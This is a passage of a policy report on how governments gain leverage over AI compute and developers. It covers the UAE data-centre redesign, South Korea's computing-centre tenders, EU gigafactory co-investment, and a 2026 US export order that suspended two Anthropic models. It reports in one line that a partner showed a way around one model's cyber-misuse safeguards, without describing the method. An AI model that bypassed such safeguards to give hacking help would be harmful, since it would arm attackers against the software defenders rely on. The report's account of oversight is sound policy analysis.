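Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was redesigning the project, The Straits Times reported in September. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with added protection, and the other four will probably go to sites around the country. Officials were considering putting data halls underground and using mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could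 not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost.

*Just Security* modelled some of the costs, assuming a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computers, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. On a $30 billion project, the insurance would cost $150 million a year. Under these assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Before the war, the UAE was slightly faster at connecting a 100-megawatt site, taking about 22 months compared with two years in the United States.

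No known licence condition requires anyone to defend the campus against missiles. Its operators can hire guards and use thicker concrete, but only a state can run air defences. Britain and France were held liable for poorly protecting the Channel Tunnel at Sangatte because they had made a general promise to do what the tunnel needed. It is not known whether the UAE has made any such promise to OpenAI or Oracle. Their contracts would need to specify who pays for interceptors and whether rent stops if a data hall is destroyed. The United States faces a similar question about its own responsibility, since it encouraged its companies to put valuable equipment within range of Iran.

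The redesign could also make American oversight harder. Several smaller, partly underground sites would be safer from drones than one huge campus, but they would be harder to monitor by satellite, and inspectors would have more places to visit. If Washington wants to keep track of the chips, it should ask for inspection rights at the new sites while they are still being designed.

### What the UAE itself controls

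The UAE controls almost everything at the site that it does not have to import. It decides where the data centres go and how much power they get. It can pass laws on data or AI that bind every company there, including the American ones, and its police decide what happens if an inspector is refused entry. It also influences the choice of builders, tenants and guards through G42. In an extreme case it could seize the machines, though it would struggle to replace them.

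The UAE has much less control over what the machines do. If OpenAI and Oracle run the models and cloud services, Emirati officials would have to ask an American company what a customer was training. The UAE could require the company by law to answer, or require safety tests before a model trained in Abu Dhabi went on sale. American export law would not prevent either. The UAE does not appear to have imposed such requirements on this campus, and it may not want to start while it is trying to win back nervous investors.

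The UAE's money also gives it some influence over American companies that need capital, and so perhaps over the officials who license them. The Emirati fund MGX was among the founding shareholders named for the American Stargate venture. Emirati funds can invest elsewhere if they dislike Washington's terms, and MGX has recently backed a data centre near Paris with the French AI company Mistral.

The UAE has until the April deadline to decide whether to sell most of G42 to Americans. If it sells, it will keep receiving chips, but Washington will gain lasting power over the firm that owns the UAE's largest data centre. If it refuses, G42 must apply again, and American officials will have another chance to set the conditions they left out in July.

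## Public co-investment in South Korea and the European Union

Washington could set terms in Abu Dhabi because American law governs the chips. South Korea and the European Union import most of their advanced AI chips, so they lack this leverage over the companies that build data centres on their territory. Both have offered money instead. South Korea is buying shares in a project company, while the EU plans to buy computing time.

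### South Korea's three tenders

South Korea wants its National AI Computing Center to rent computing power to companies, universities and research organisations. In April 2025 a group of ministries published a timetable in *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025) (roughly, "follow-up measures to the plan for strengthening national AI capacity"). They expected to set up the project company that October and open the centre around 2027. The project would cost up to 2.5 trillion won, or about $1.7 billion.

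The first tender gave the public side 51% of the project company. A buyback clause, or *put option*, let the public shareholders require the private partners to buy back the public shares with interest. The centre also had to favour South Korean AI chips. The April plan set the share of those chips at up to 50% by 2030, though later press reports described this as a requirement to reach 50%.

The first tender for South Korea's National AI Computing Center closed on 30 May 2025 with no bids, and the science ministry reopened it on 2 June with the same requirements, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Project Fails to Attract Bidders in First Tender*. The second round attracted no bids either.

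Companies objected mainly to how the project divided money and control. The government had capped its investment at 200 billion won and left private partners to fund the rest, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*. Industry sources told Bizhankook, a South Korean business news site, that they disliked the government's majority stake, the buyback clause and the risk that the state would classify the company as a public institution. One said a firm would have to invest hundreds of billions of won and would struggle to recover it if the project failed.

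A rough calculation supports the complaint. If the state had paid 200 billion won for its 51%, the private partners would have paid about 192 billion for their 49%. If the company had then collapsed, they would have lost their 192 billion and owed the state its 200 billion plus interest. They would have borne all of the shareholders' losses while holding a minority of the votes.

The ministry changed the terms in a third tender on 8 September (Asia Business Daily, *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%*).

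| Term | First two tenders | Third tender |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of the company | 51% | Under 30% |
| Buyback of public shares | Private partners must pay, with interest | Removed |
| South Korean chips | Up to 50% by 2030 | Bidders propose their own plan |
| Classification as a public institution | Possible | Ruled out |
| Tax credit on investment | 1–10% | 15–25% |

The private partners would also choose the services and set the prices. Taxpayers would have some protection because two state-backed banks would hold preferred shares, whose holders are normally paid before ordinary shareholders.

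Only one consortium bid under the new terms. Led by the technology company Samsung SDS, it proposed a site in Haenam, in the south-west, on 21 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam*. Its members include Samsung Electronics, the telecoms company KT, and Naver Cloud and Kakao, which both belong to groups that develop AI models. After two failed tenders, the ministry had little room to demand more from its only bidder.

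Because the ministry changed so many terms at once, it is impossible to tell from this case which one had deterred bidders. The buyback clause is a strong candidate, since both reports on the complaints mention it and it put the most money at risk. Companies might have accepted a 51% public stake without that clause. The tenders are also poor evidence that safety conditions deter investors, because none of the disputed terms concerned safety.

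The project has since fallen behind schedule. The ministry named the group its preferred negotiating partner in early 2026, after a technical evaluation and a financial review by state lenders, according to Digital Today. Financial News (2026) reported the delay in January but said the head of Samsung SDS planned to break ground in July. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* reported that the ministry signed an implementation agreement and a shareholders' agreement in May. Construction was due to begin in 2026, but it is unclear whether it had begun by early December. Samsung SDS says the centre is due to have more than 15,000 advanced chips by 2028.

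### What a 29% stake buys

The project company starts with 400 billion won of share capital, of which 116 billion is public and 284 billion private, according to MLex's *Samsung SDS-led group selected for South Korea's national AI computing center* (2026). The public side therefore owns 29%. Samsung SDS alone owns 30%, according to Breezeinflow's *The State Is Paying for AI*.

Under South Korean law, the government can classify a company as a public institution if it holds at least 30% of the shares and effectively controls the company. The state's 29% stake stays below that threshold, but gives it much less influence than a 51% stake, which would have let it win ordinary shareholder votes. It cannot even block the biggest decisions, such as rewriting the company's articles, because blocking them takes more than a third of the votes cast. The state-backed banks may have even less influence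 if their preferred shares carry no votes.

The consortium also includes the province of South Jeolla, which might vote with the national government. The shareholders' agreement could also give the public side a veto over specified decisions, as a special share would, but published descriptions of the deal don't mention one. Without a veto, the holding provides a share of the profits but little control, much like the proposed US stake in OpenAI.

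The government's shares do not give it any computing time. It will get access mostly as a customer, because it plans to send publicly funded research and digital projects to the centre. It cannot set the price, although the third tender gave credit to bidders that offered support for small firms and universities.

The South Korean government is investing about 1.46 trillion won to buy 13,000 chips, which it is placing with Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. This investment is more than twelve times the government's share capital in the computing centre. A government that buys chips can reserve them for universities or start-ups in the purchase contract, without needing to win a shareholder vote.

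None of the published terms lets the public partner inspect or halt a training run. It is unclear whether the original 51% public stake would have allowed this. A majority owner could have told the project company to write testing duties into its customer contracts, but the first tender did not require it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does put safety duties on developers of the largest models, and these do not depend on the government owning shares.

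The state may get more influence from its loans. The project company still has to raise about 2.1 trillion won beyond its share capital, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank has up to 2.5 trillion won available for such projects. The bank could ask for security audits and usage records before it releases the money.

### How the EU plans to buy computing time

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments. It now also runs the programme for *AI gigafactories*, which are privately led sites with at least three times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful public AI supercomputer. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* counted 76 early proposals from companies in 2025, for 60 sites in 16 countries.

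The legal basis for EU co-investment is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, which lets the EU pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing equipment. One or more national governments must at least match this, so public money can cover about a third of the cost of the chips, storage and networks. The private consortium pays the rest, plus the cost of the building and all the running costs.

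The regulation allows EuroHPC to pay in two ways. It can contribute to the equipment and own a corresponding part of it for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), published with the call for bids in July, offer only the purchase of time, so the EU will be a customer rather than a part-owner of the machines. An earlier guide, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, had said that bidders would be able to choose.

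The call has two categories of site, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

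Across seven sites, this comes to €5 billion from the EU, and national governments would add at least as much. The European Commission expects another €20 billion or more from private investors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, bringing the total to about €30 billion. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is firm, because the other €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028. With matching national funds, the firm public commitment is about €2 billion, or a fifteenth of the total.

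Computing time is divided in proportion to the money each public partner pays. For example, suppose a medium site receives €200 million of public money in its first phase and charges €2 per chip-hour:

- Hours bought: €200 million ÷ €2 = 100 million chip-hours
- Hours in five years: 5 × 8,760 = 43,800
- Chips in constant use: 100 million ÷ 43,800 ≈ 2,300

That is about 9% of a site with 25,000 chips. It would be useful for universities and small companies, but if spread evenly over the year, it would be too little to train a frontier model. If the public partners instead received their share all at once, they could use every chip for about 33 days a year, which might be enough for a serious attempt at training one. EuroHPC asked for this option, but the operator only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis", so a government that wants to train its own large model would need a firmer commitment.

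In the first contract for a medium site, half of the public partners' computing time will go to managed tools for developers and half to ready-made AI services, such as access to existing models. EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for using the EU's share. Public bodies and small companies doing innovation work get it free, and projects that develop open frontier models can compete for some of it.

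National governments have less influence than one might expect from the money they contribute. A host government must commit funds before it knows which bidder will win, and EuroHPC said in its FAQs that member states would have no role in evaluating or selecting bids. This is partly because EU state aid law restricts subsidies that a national government chooses to give. If France could pick the consortium it paid for, the payment would look more like French aid to a favoured company. The arrangement reduces favouritism, but it also prevents the host from offering its money to whichever bidder accepts the strictest safety terms.

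Eighteen member states have joined the purchase, but EuroHPC had not announced any winners by 5 December 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives later deadlines than the original 12 November. Bids for large sites closed on 3 December, while bidders for medium sites have until 4 February 2027, so that governments can finish their national budgets. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites, so the first may not operate until the second half of 2028.

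### Who may own and use a gigafactory

Each consortium needs a *coordinator*, a company or public body that leads the project and signs the contract. European owners must control the coordinator. EuroHPC defines control broadly, counting not just a majority of shares but also vetoes, board seats, and commercial or financial ties that give someone decisive influence. If a coordinator depended on one American customer for nearly all its income, EuroHPC might decide that the customer controlled it.

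Other members of the consortium can come from a long list of countries, including the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The *hosting entity*, which operates the site, must be established in a member state, but the regulation does not require European ownership. Staff of the coordinator or hosting entity must do critical work, such as system administration, inside the EU.

The biggest exception to the sovereignty rules is for large customers. An American cloud company that rented half of a gigafactory could run that half under its own arrangements, and most of the rules would not apply to the services it sold there. In March, KI Bundesverband (2026), an association of German AI companies, had urged EuroHPC to exclude consortia dominated by large non-European cloud companies. The final rules prevent such companies from controlling the coordinator but still allow them to be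 the main customer.

However, the operator must screen users across the whole site, including the end users of those cloud companies. This gives EuroHPC more say over who uses a gigafactory than South Korea's tender gave its government.

American law will probably reach the sites too. EuroHPC wants their core infrastructure to be immune from foreign laws that could compromise EU interests. But EuroHPC JU's preliminary slides from June, *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), say that operators with American chips would have to comply with US restrictions on using them. A site that relies on American chips therefore can't be fully independent of the US government. European chips would solve this, and EuroHPC encourages bidders to consider them for the second phase but doesn't require them.

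The security duties are general. Operators must protect the buildings, keep backups, plan for disasters and store operational data in the EU. For sensitive work, such as defence research, they must also meet the standards in NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. National authorities can already inspect data-centre and cloud companies under NIS2, so this part of the contract adds less than it seems to. The call's minimum requirements set no separate standard for protecting model weights.

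### If the operator sells or fails

Every gigafactory will have a *public governance body*, made up of representatives of the Commission and the governments that pay for the site. The regulation requires its approval in advance for three kinds of decision:

- access agreements with foreign organisations that might raise security or strategic concerns
- major changes in ownership, control or finances, including moving critical assets out of the EU
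- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose

The governance body's power to refuse a buyer for the project company works much like a special share, although the EU owns no shares. The body could, for example, reject an offer from a Gulf fund. The operator must also report any change of control at once, and EuroHPC may have to end the contract if a company from an ineligible country takes over. Losing the contract would hurt an operator that depended on public money, but it might matter little to one with a rich new owner.

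Buying computing time protects public money better than it protects access. Payments start only after the site has passed a technical audit, and the June slides describe quarterly payments for services already delivered. A site that never opened would therefore delay the public buyers but lose them little money. But if an operator went bankrupt in its third year, they would own none of the chips and might have to find computing time elsewhere. EuroHPC would have owned some of the machines under the equipment option it dropped.

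Liability depends on how the bidders organise themselves. If several companies bid as a group, each is liable for the whole contract. EuroHPC prefers them to set up a project company, which normally limits its shareholders' losses to what they invested. But a new project company is unlikely to meet the financial requirements by itself and may have to rely on a richer company's accounts. EuroHPC can then require that company to sign the contract or guarantee its performance. It should do so, because otherwise it could be left with a claim against a project company that has no money to pay it.

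The regulation gives the public side no step-in right. EuroHPC could use such a right better than most ministries could, because it already works with organisations that host supercomputers and might find a replacement operator among them.

### Could the EU stop a training run?

Neither the regulation nor the minimum requirements in the call give the public partners a right to inspect or halt a private customer's training run. The technical audits check whether the promised chips work. The yearly audit report covers how the EU's own computing time was used. The governance body monitors what types of users a site has, but if it thinks the screening is too weak, it can only suggest improvements.

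The body's power over foreign access could still prevent some dangerous projects. If a foreign developer with suspected military links asked for 20,000 chips, the body could refuse the agreement. But a French or German developer training an equally dangerous model would not need its approval. One risky training run would probably not count as a change in the site's strategic purpose either, since gigafactories exist to train large models.

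The framework contract that winners sign may contain more detailed rights to audit or suspend services. The regulation requires the contract to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" to protect the EU's interests and security, and officials could interpret that to include inspections of high-risk training. An operator would reasonably ask officials to put that interpretation in writing before it signed.

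EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for using the EU's share of computing time, so it could more simply require anyone who receives a large free allocation to submit the finished model for independent testing before release. This wouldn't affect the other nine-tenths of the site, but it would need no new law or agreement from the operator's commercial customers.

The EU's main safety powers over private developers come from its AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models and, if necessary, restrict their sale in the EU. These powers apply equally to models trained outside the EU and do not depend on the EU's investment in gigafactories.

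### Is the money worth spending?

The case against subsidy is that AI companies can pay for their own data centres. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that governments should not spend scarce public money on a lucrative industry. They modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and found that opening a year late would cost about $550 million over its life, while losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million. The figures depend on many assumptions, but the conclusion that speed matters more than modest subsidies is plausible.

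In the model, starting a data centre typically takes 40 months in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States. In June 2025, the Commission received its 76 proposals and the Stargate site in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its call.

Waiting for public money can be expensive. EuroHPC expects a medium site to need 15 to 30 megawatts at first. If the cost of delay rises in proportion to power, a year's wait would cost the site roughly $80–165 million. The public buyers would pay it at least €200 million over five years, but it would have to supply computing time in return, so the delay could easily cancel out the benefit.

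Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments offer faster reviews to projects that meet conditions, such as using clean energy or investing in the grid. Biden's plan for federal land made a similar offer, and its conditions included model testing. These offers work only if officials can shorten the wait.

Supporters of public investment can reply that a government that contributes nothing has no contract in which to set terms. Britain endorsed Stargate UK without buying anything and had no claim when OpenAI paused it. The bidders EuroHPC selects, by contrast, will owe it computing time and need its permission to sell the site. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* describes EuroHPC's purchase of computing time as a "strong public anchor" for private investment. A bank is more willing to lend to a site with a five-year public customer,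 so even a small purchase can give the buyer some bargaining power before the loans close.

Belfield (2024) made a more ambitious case for public money in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with companies, at facilities with extensive security controls. He argued that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies. He also wanted regulators to approve risky training runs in advance, audit data centres and halt runs that broke the rules. South Korea and the EU have adopted the idea of partnering with industry, but without these controls.

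In its 2025 proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, the European Commission stated that the public interest in investing alongside companies was to let Europe develop and use the next generation of AI models. South Korea wanted more computing power and a market for its own chips. Public money is a reasonable way for a government to get reserved computing time, which it can't easily demand by law from a private business. Public money is less necessary for safety rules, since a parliament can legislate them.

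Where a legislature is unwilling to act, officials can still use public funding to seek safety terms, if they ask for them before they pay. EuroHPC will have another chance to do so when it negotiates the second-phase contracts, which account for four-fifths of the EU money it plans to spend.

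## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two leading AI models off the market with a letter. The government owned no part of their developer, Anthropic, and was not financing its data centres. It relied on export law, which also gives it power over chips bound for Abu Dhabi. South Korea and the EU, by contrast, offered companies large sums without gaining any clear power to halt a private training run.

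### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

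Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It warned that companies that had built Fable into their products could face interruptions too.

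The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a listed group of "trusted partners" use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

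Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) set out what the company would do for the government from then on:

- give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release
- tell officials quickly about serious ways around the safeguards, and let them test the fixes
- provide staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research
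- help to write a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing across the industry

The third promise, surprisingly, gives the government computing time. The 2025 plan for the Abu Dhabi campus reserved none for Washington, and the Energy Department let bidders at Oak Ridge choose whether to offer any. But Anthropic did not publish the size of the allocation. The promises appeared in a company announcement with no penalty for breaking them, so Anthropic's main reason to keep them is that Lutnick could send another letter. They also built on nearly two years of joint testing, so not all of them resulted from the order.

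### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

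Officials used an *"is informed" letter*, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explained that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce had never used them on this scale.

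According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Those departments would have reviewed a licence application.

The weak point is whether using a model counts as an export. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that a Fable user receives no such release, because the user sees only the model's answers and never its weights or source code. The bureau had written in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

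*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce clearly had that power already. Export law fits model weights better than remote access, because the weights are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling only the weights would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff.

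Commerce could argue that access may still give away some of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggested, that an answer containing the information needed for a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology. Neither argument fits the letter well, because the letter named the models, not their answers, and treated a Canadian accountant the same as a Russian intelligence officer.

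On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, as The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted. It is unclear whether a court will ever rule on the order.

The doubts about the law made little difference in June, because a wilful breach of export law can mean prison and no lawsuit could be resolved within 90 minutes. A government can therefore stop a company for a few weeks even when its legal power is uncertain, as long as the penalty for wrongly defying it is severe enough.

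### The reasons and the objections

The government feared that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model's hacking abilities. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a way to do this. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls reluctantly after the company refused. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's model-testing body.

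Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company thought the problem was narrow, and said that other public models could do the same things without anyone bypassing a safeguard. It also argued that no developer can make its safeguards perfect, so withdrawing every model with a flaw of this kind would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

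Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with a transparent process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for something similar in an essay earlier that month.

Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account of the flaw needs some caution. But the government lifted the order after the company trained a better filter against the reported technique, without requiring a broader redesign. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, an 18-day worldwide shutdown was a heavy response.

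Critics suspected a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a public quarrel, and in June Commerce reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that it showed he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the decision didn't seem to follow any reasoned or transparent process.

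Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June. They asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Anthropic was therefore not the only company under pressure. OpenAI had received a request and Anthropic an order, which looks like unequal treatment, though Anthropic had reportedly turned down an earlier request.

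The secrecy is a stronger ground for complaint than the motive. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether a decision was made for security reasons or out of a grudge. That also hurts an administration acting in good faith, because it cannot prove its good faith.

### What the order left running

The order controlled who could use two named models. Its terms did not require Anthropic to stop training new models or close a data centre. The company's American staff could still work with both models, its customers could still use its older models, and the owners of its buildings could still collect rent. If Anthropic had finished a more dangerous model on 13 June, Commerce would probably have needed another letter to control it.

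The order also gave officials no power to inspect anything, so they could not enter a server room, read training logs or check how well Anthropic protected its weights. Commerce almost completely controlled the release of Fable for 18 days but gained no control over security. Even the promised early access to future models depends on the company's cooperation.

The order worked within hours because everyone who used Fable had to go through servers where Anthropic could turn it off. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* went too far in arguing that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint and are therefore a poor fit for software. The institute would be right about a model that anyone can download, or one that a thief has copied.

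The order harmed the government's own side. American and allied organisations were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their software, and its sudden removal set back their defences, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted.

The US government had no contract requiring it to compensate Anthropic, whereas Britain and France might owe Eurotunnel compensation for stopping its trains. Commerce could stop Fable without budgeting for a claim, which makes the power quick to use in an emergency but also easy to misuse. Investors have noticed the risk, and Bove wrote that the possibility of another shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plan to go public.

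### Which of the other measures bind

The administration took several other steps on frontier AI in 2026, but none had the same immediate effect on a model already on sale.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon label on Anthropic, February | The Pentagon, and its contractors in their defence work | Nothing, but the developer loses business |
| Executive order, 2 June | Federal agencies | Nothing. The developer may share a model up to 30 days before release |
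| National-security memorandum, June | Federal agencies | Nothing, unless an agency puts its terms into a contract or rule |
| Export directive, 12 June | Anthropic | Keep foreign nationals off two models (lifted 30 June) |
| Executive order, 29 September | Federal agencies | Nothing directly |
| Industry accord, 29 September | Nobody | Controls and audits that the developer has agreed to voluntarily |

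The Pentagon label came out of a contract dispute. The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

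The law was much narrower than the announcement. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive national-security systems, but not from the rest of a contractor's business. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that the label was unlawful and that the government had imposed it to punish Anthropic for its criticism. She noted that a senior official emailed Amodei the day after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a security risk, and said they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

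But the Pentagon had also issued a second label under a different statute, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some military tasks.

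The label is an unusually aggressive use of a customer's power. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because so many other firms work for the military. Hegseth used this pressure to remove limits on what an AI model could do, which shows that a government with power over a developer will not necessarily use it to make AI safer.

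Lin also found in her ruling that Anthropic could not see, change or turn off the copies of Claude already installed on the Pentagon's systems. A developer given an order like the one in June would likewise be unable to turn off any copy running on a customer's own machines.

**The 2 June order** created a voluntary process in which a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which trusted partners should get it early. Its mandatory requirements apply to agencies, which had 30 or 60 days to strengthen the government's own cyber defences, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

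Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the cybersecurity order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Ten days later, the export order on Anthropic's models showed what those implications might be. When a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may lose up to 30 days by taking part in the framework, but it risks an order with no end date if it doesn't.

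However, taking part does not guarantee safety from such an order. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still received the letter.

It is also hard to know what the process demands. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release in September, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing a law. Even if a developer has read the framework and knows what officials want, a bank deciding whether to lend against the developer's future income may not.

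The June national-security memorandum concerned the protection of models and data centres, so it came closest to meeting the security test. But a presidential memorandum, like an executive order, instructs federal agencies, so the owner of a private data centre would have to change its security measures only if an agency wrote the requirement into a regulation or a contract, such as a lease of federal land.

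Trump signed the 29 September accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as permission for the companies to press ahead while policing themselves.

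The accord's supporters can say that it gets rival companies to accept outside audits without waiting for Congress, and its text allows that the steps might later become law. But it has no penalties, and the companies were already taking some of the steps it lists. It also depends on auditors, and Gekker and colleagues found that they have no agreed standard for checking an AI company's security. One auditor could pass a company that another would fail, and either audit would satisfy the accord.

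Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Unless Congress gives the board legal powers, it can only ask companies for information. Trump also told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House issued an executive order the same day, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

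### Laws that follow the developer

Governments can also bind AI developers by statute. Jay Obernolte, one of the four House members who questioned the June order, proposed such a statute in July. If Congress passes it, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of how companies develop and release frontier models. California and the European Union already have such laws.

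California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish and follow its safety plans, even though it trains its models in Texas. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

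The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that during training. For a site with 25,000 of them, the minimum for a medium-sized EU gigafactory:

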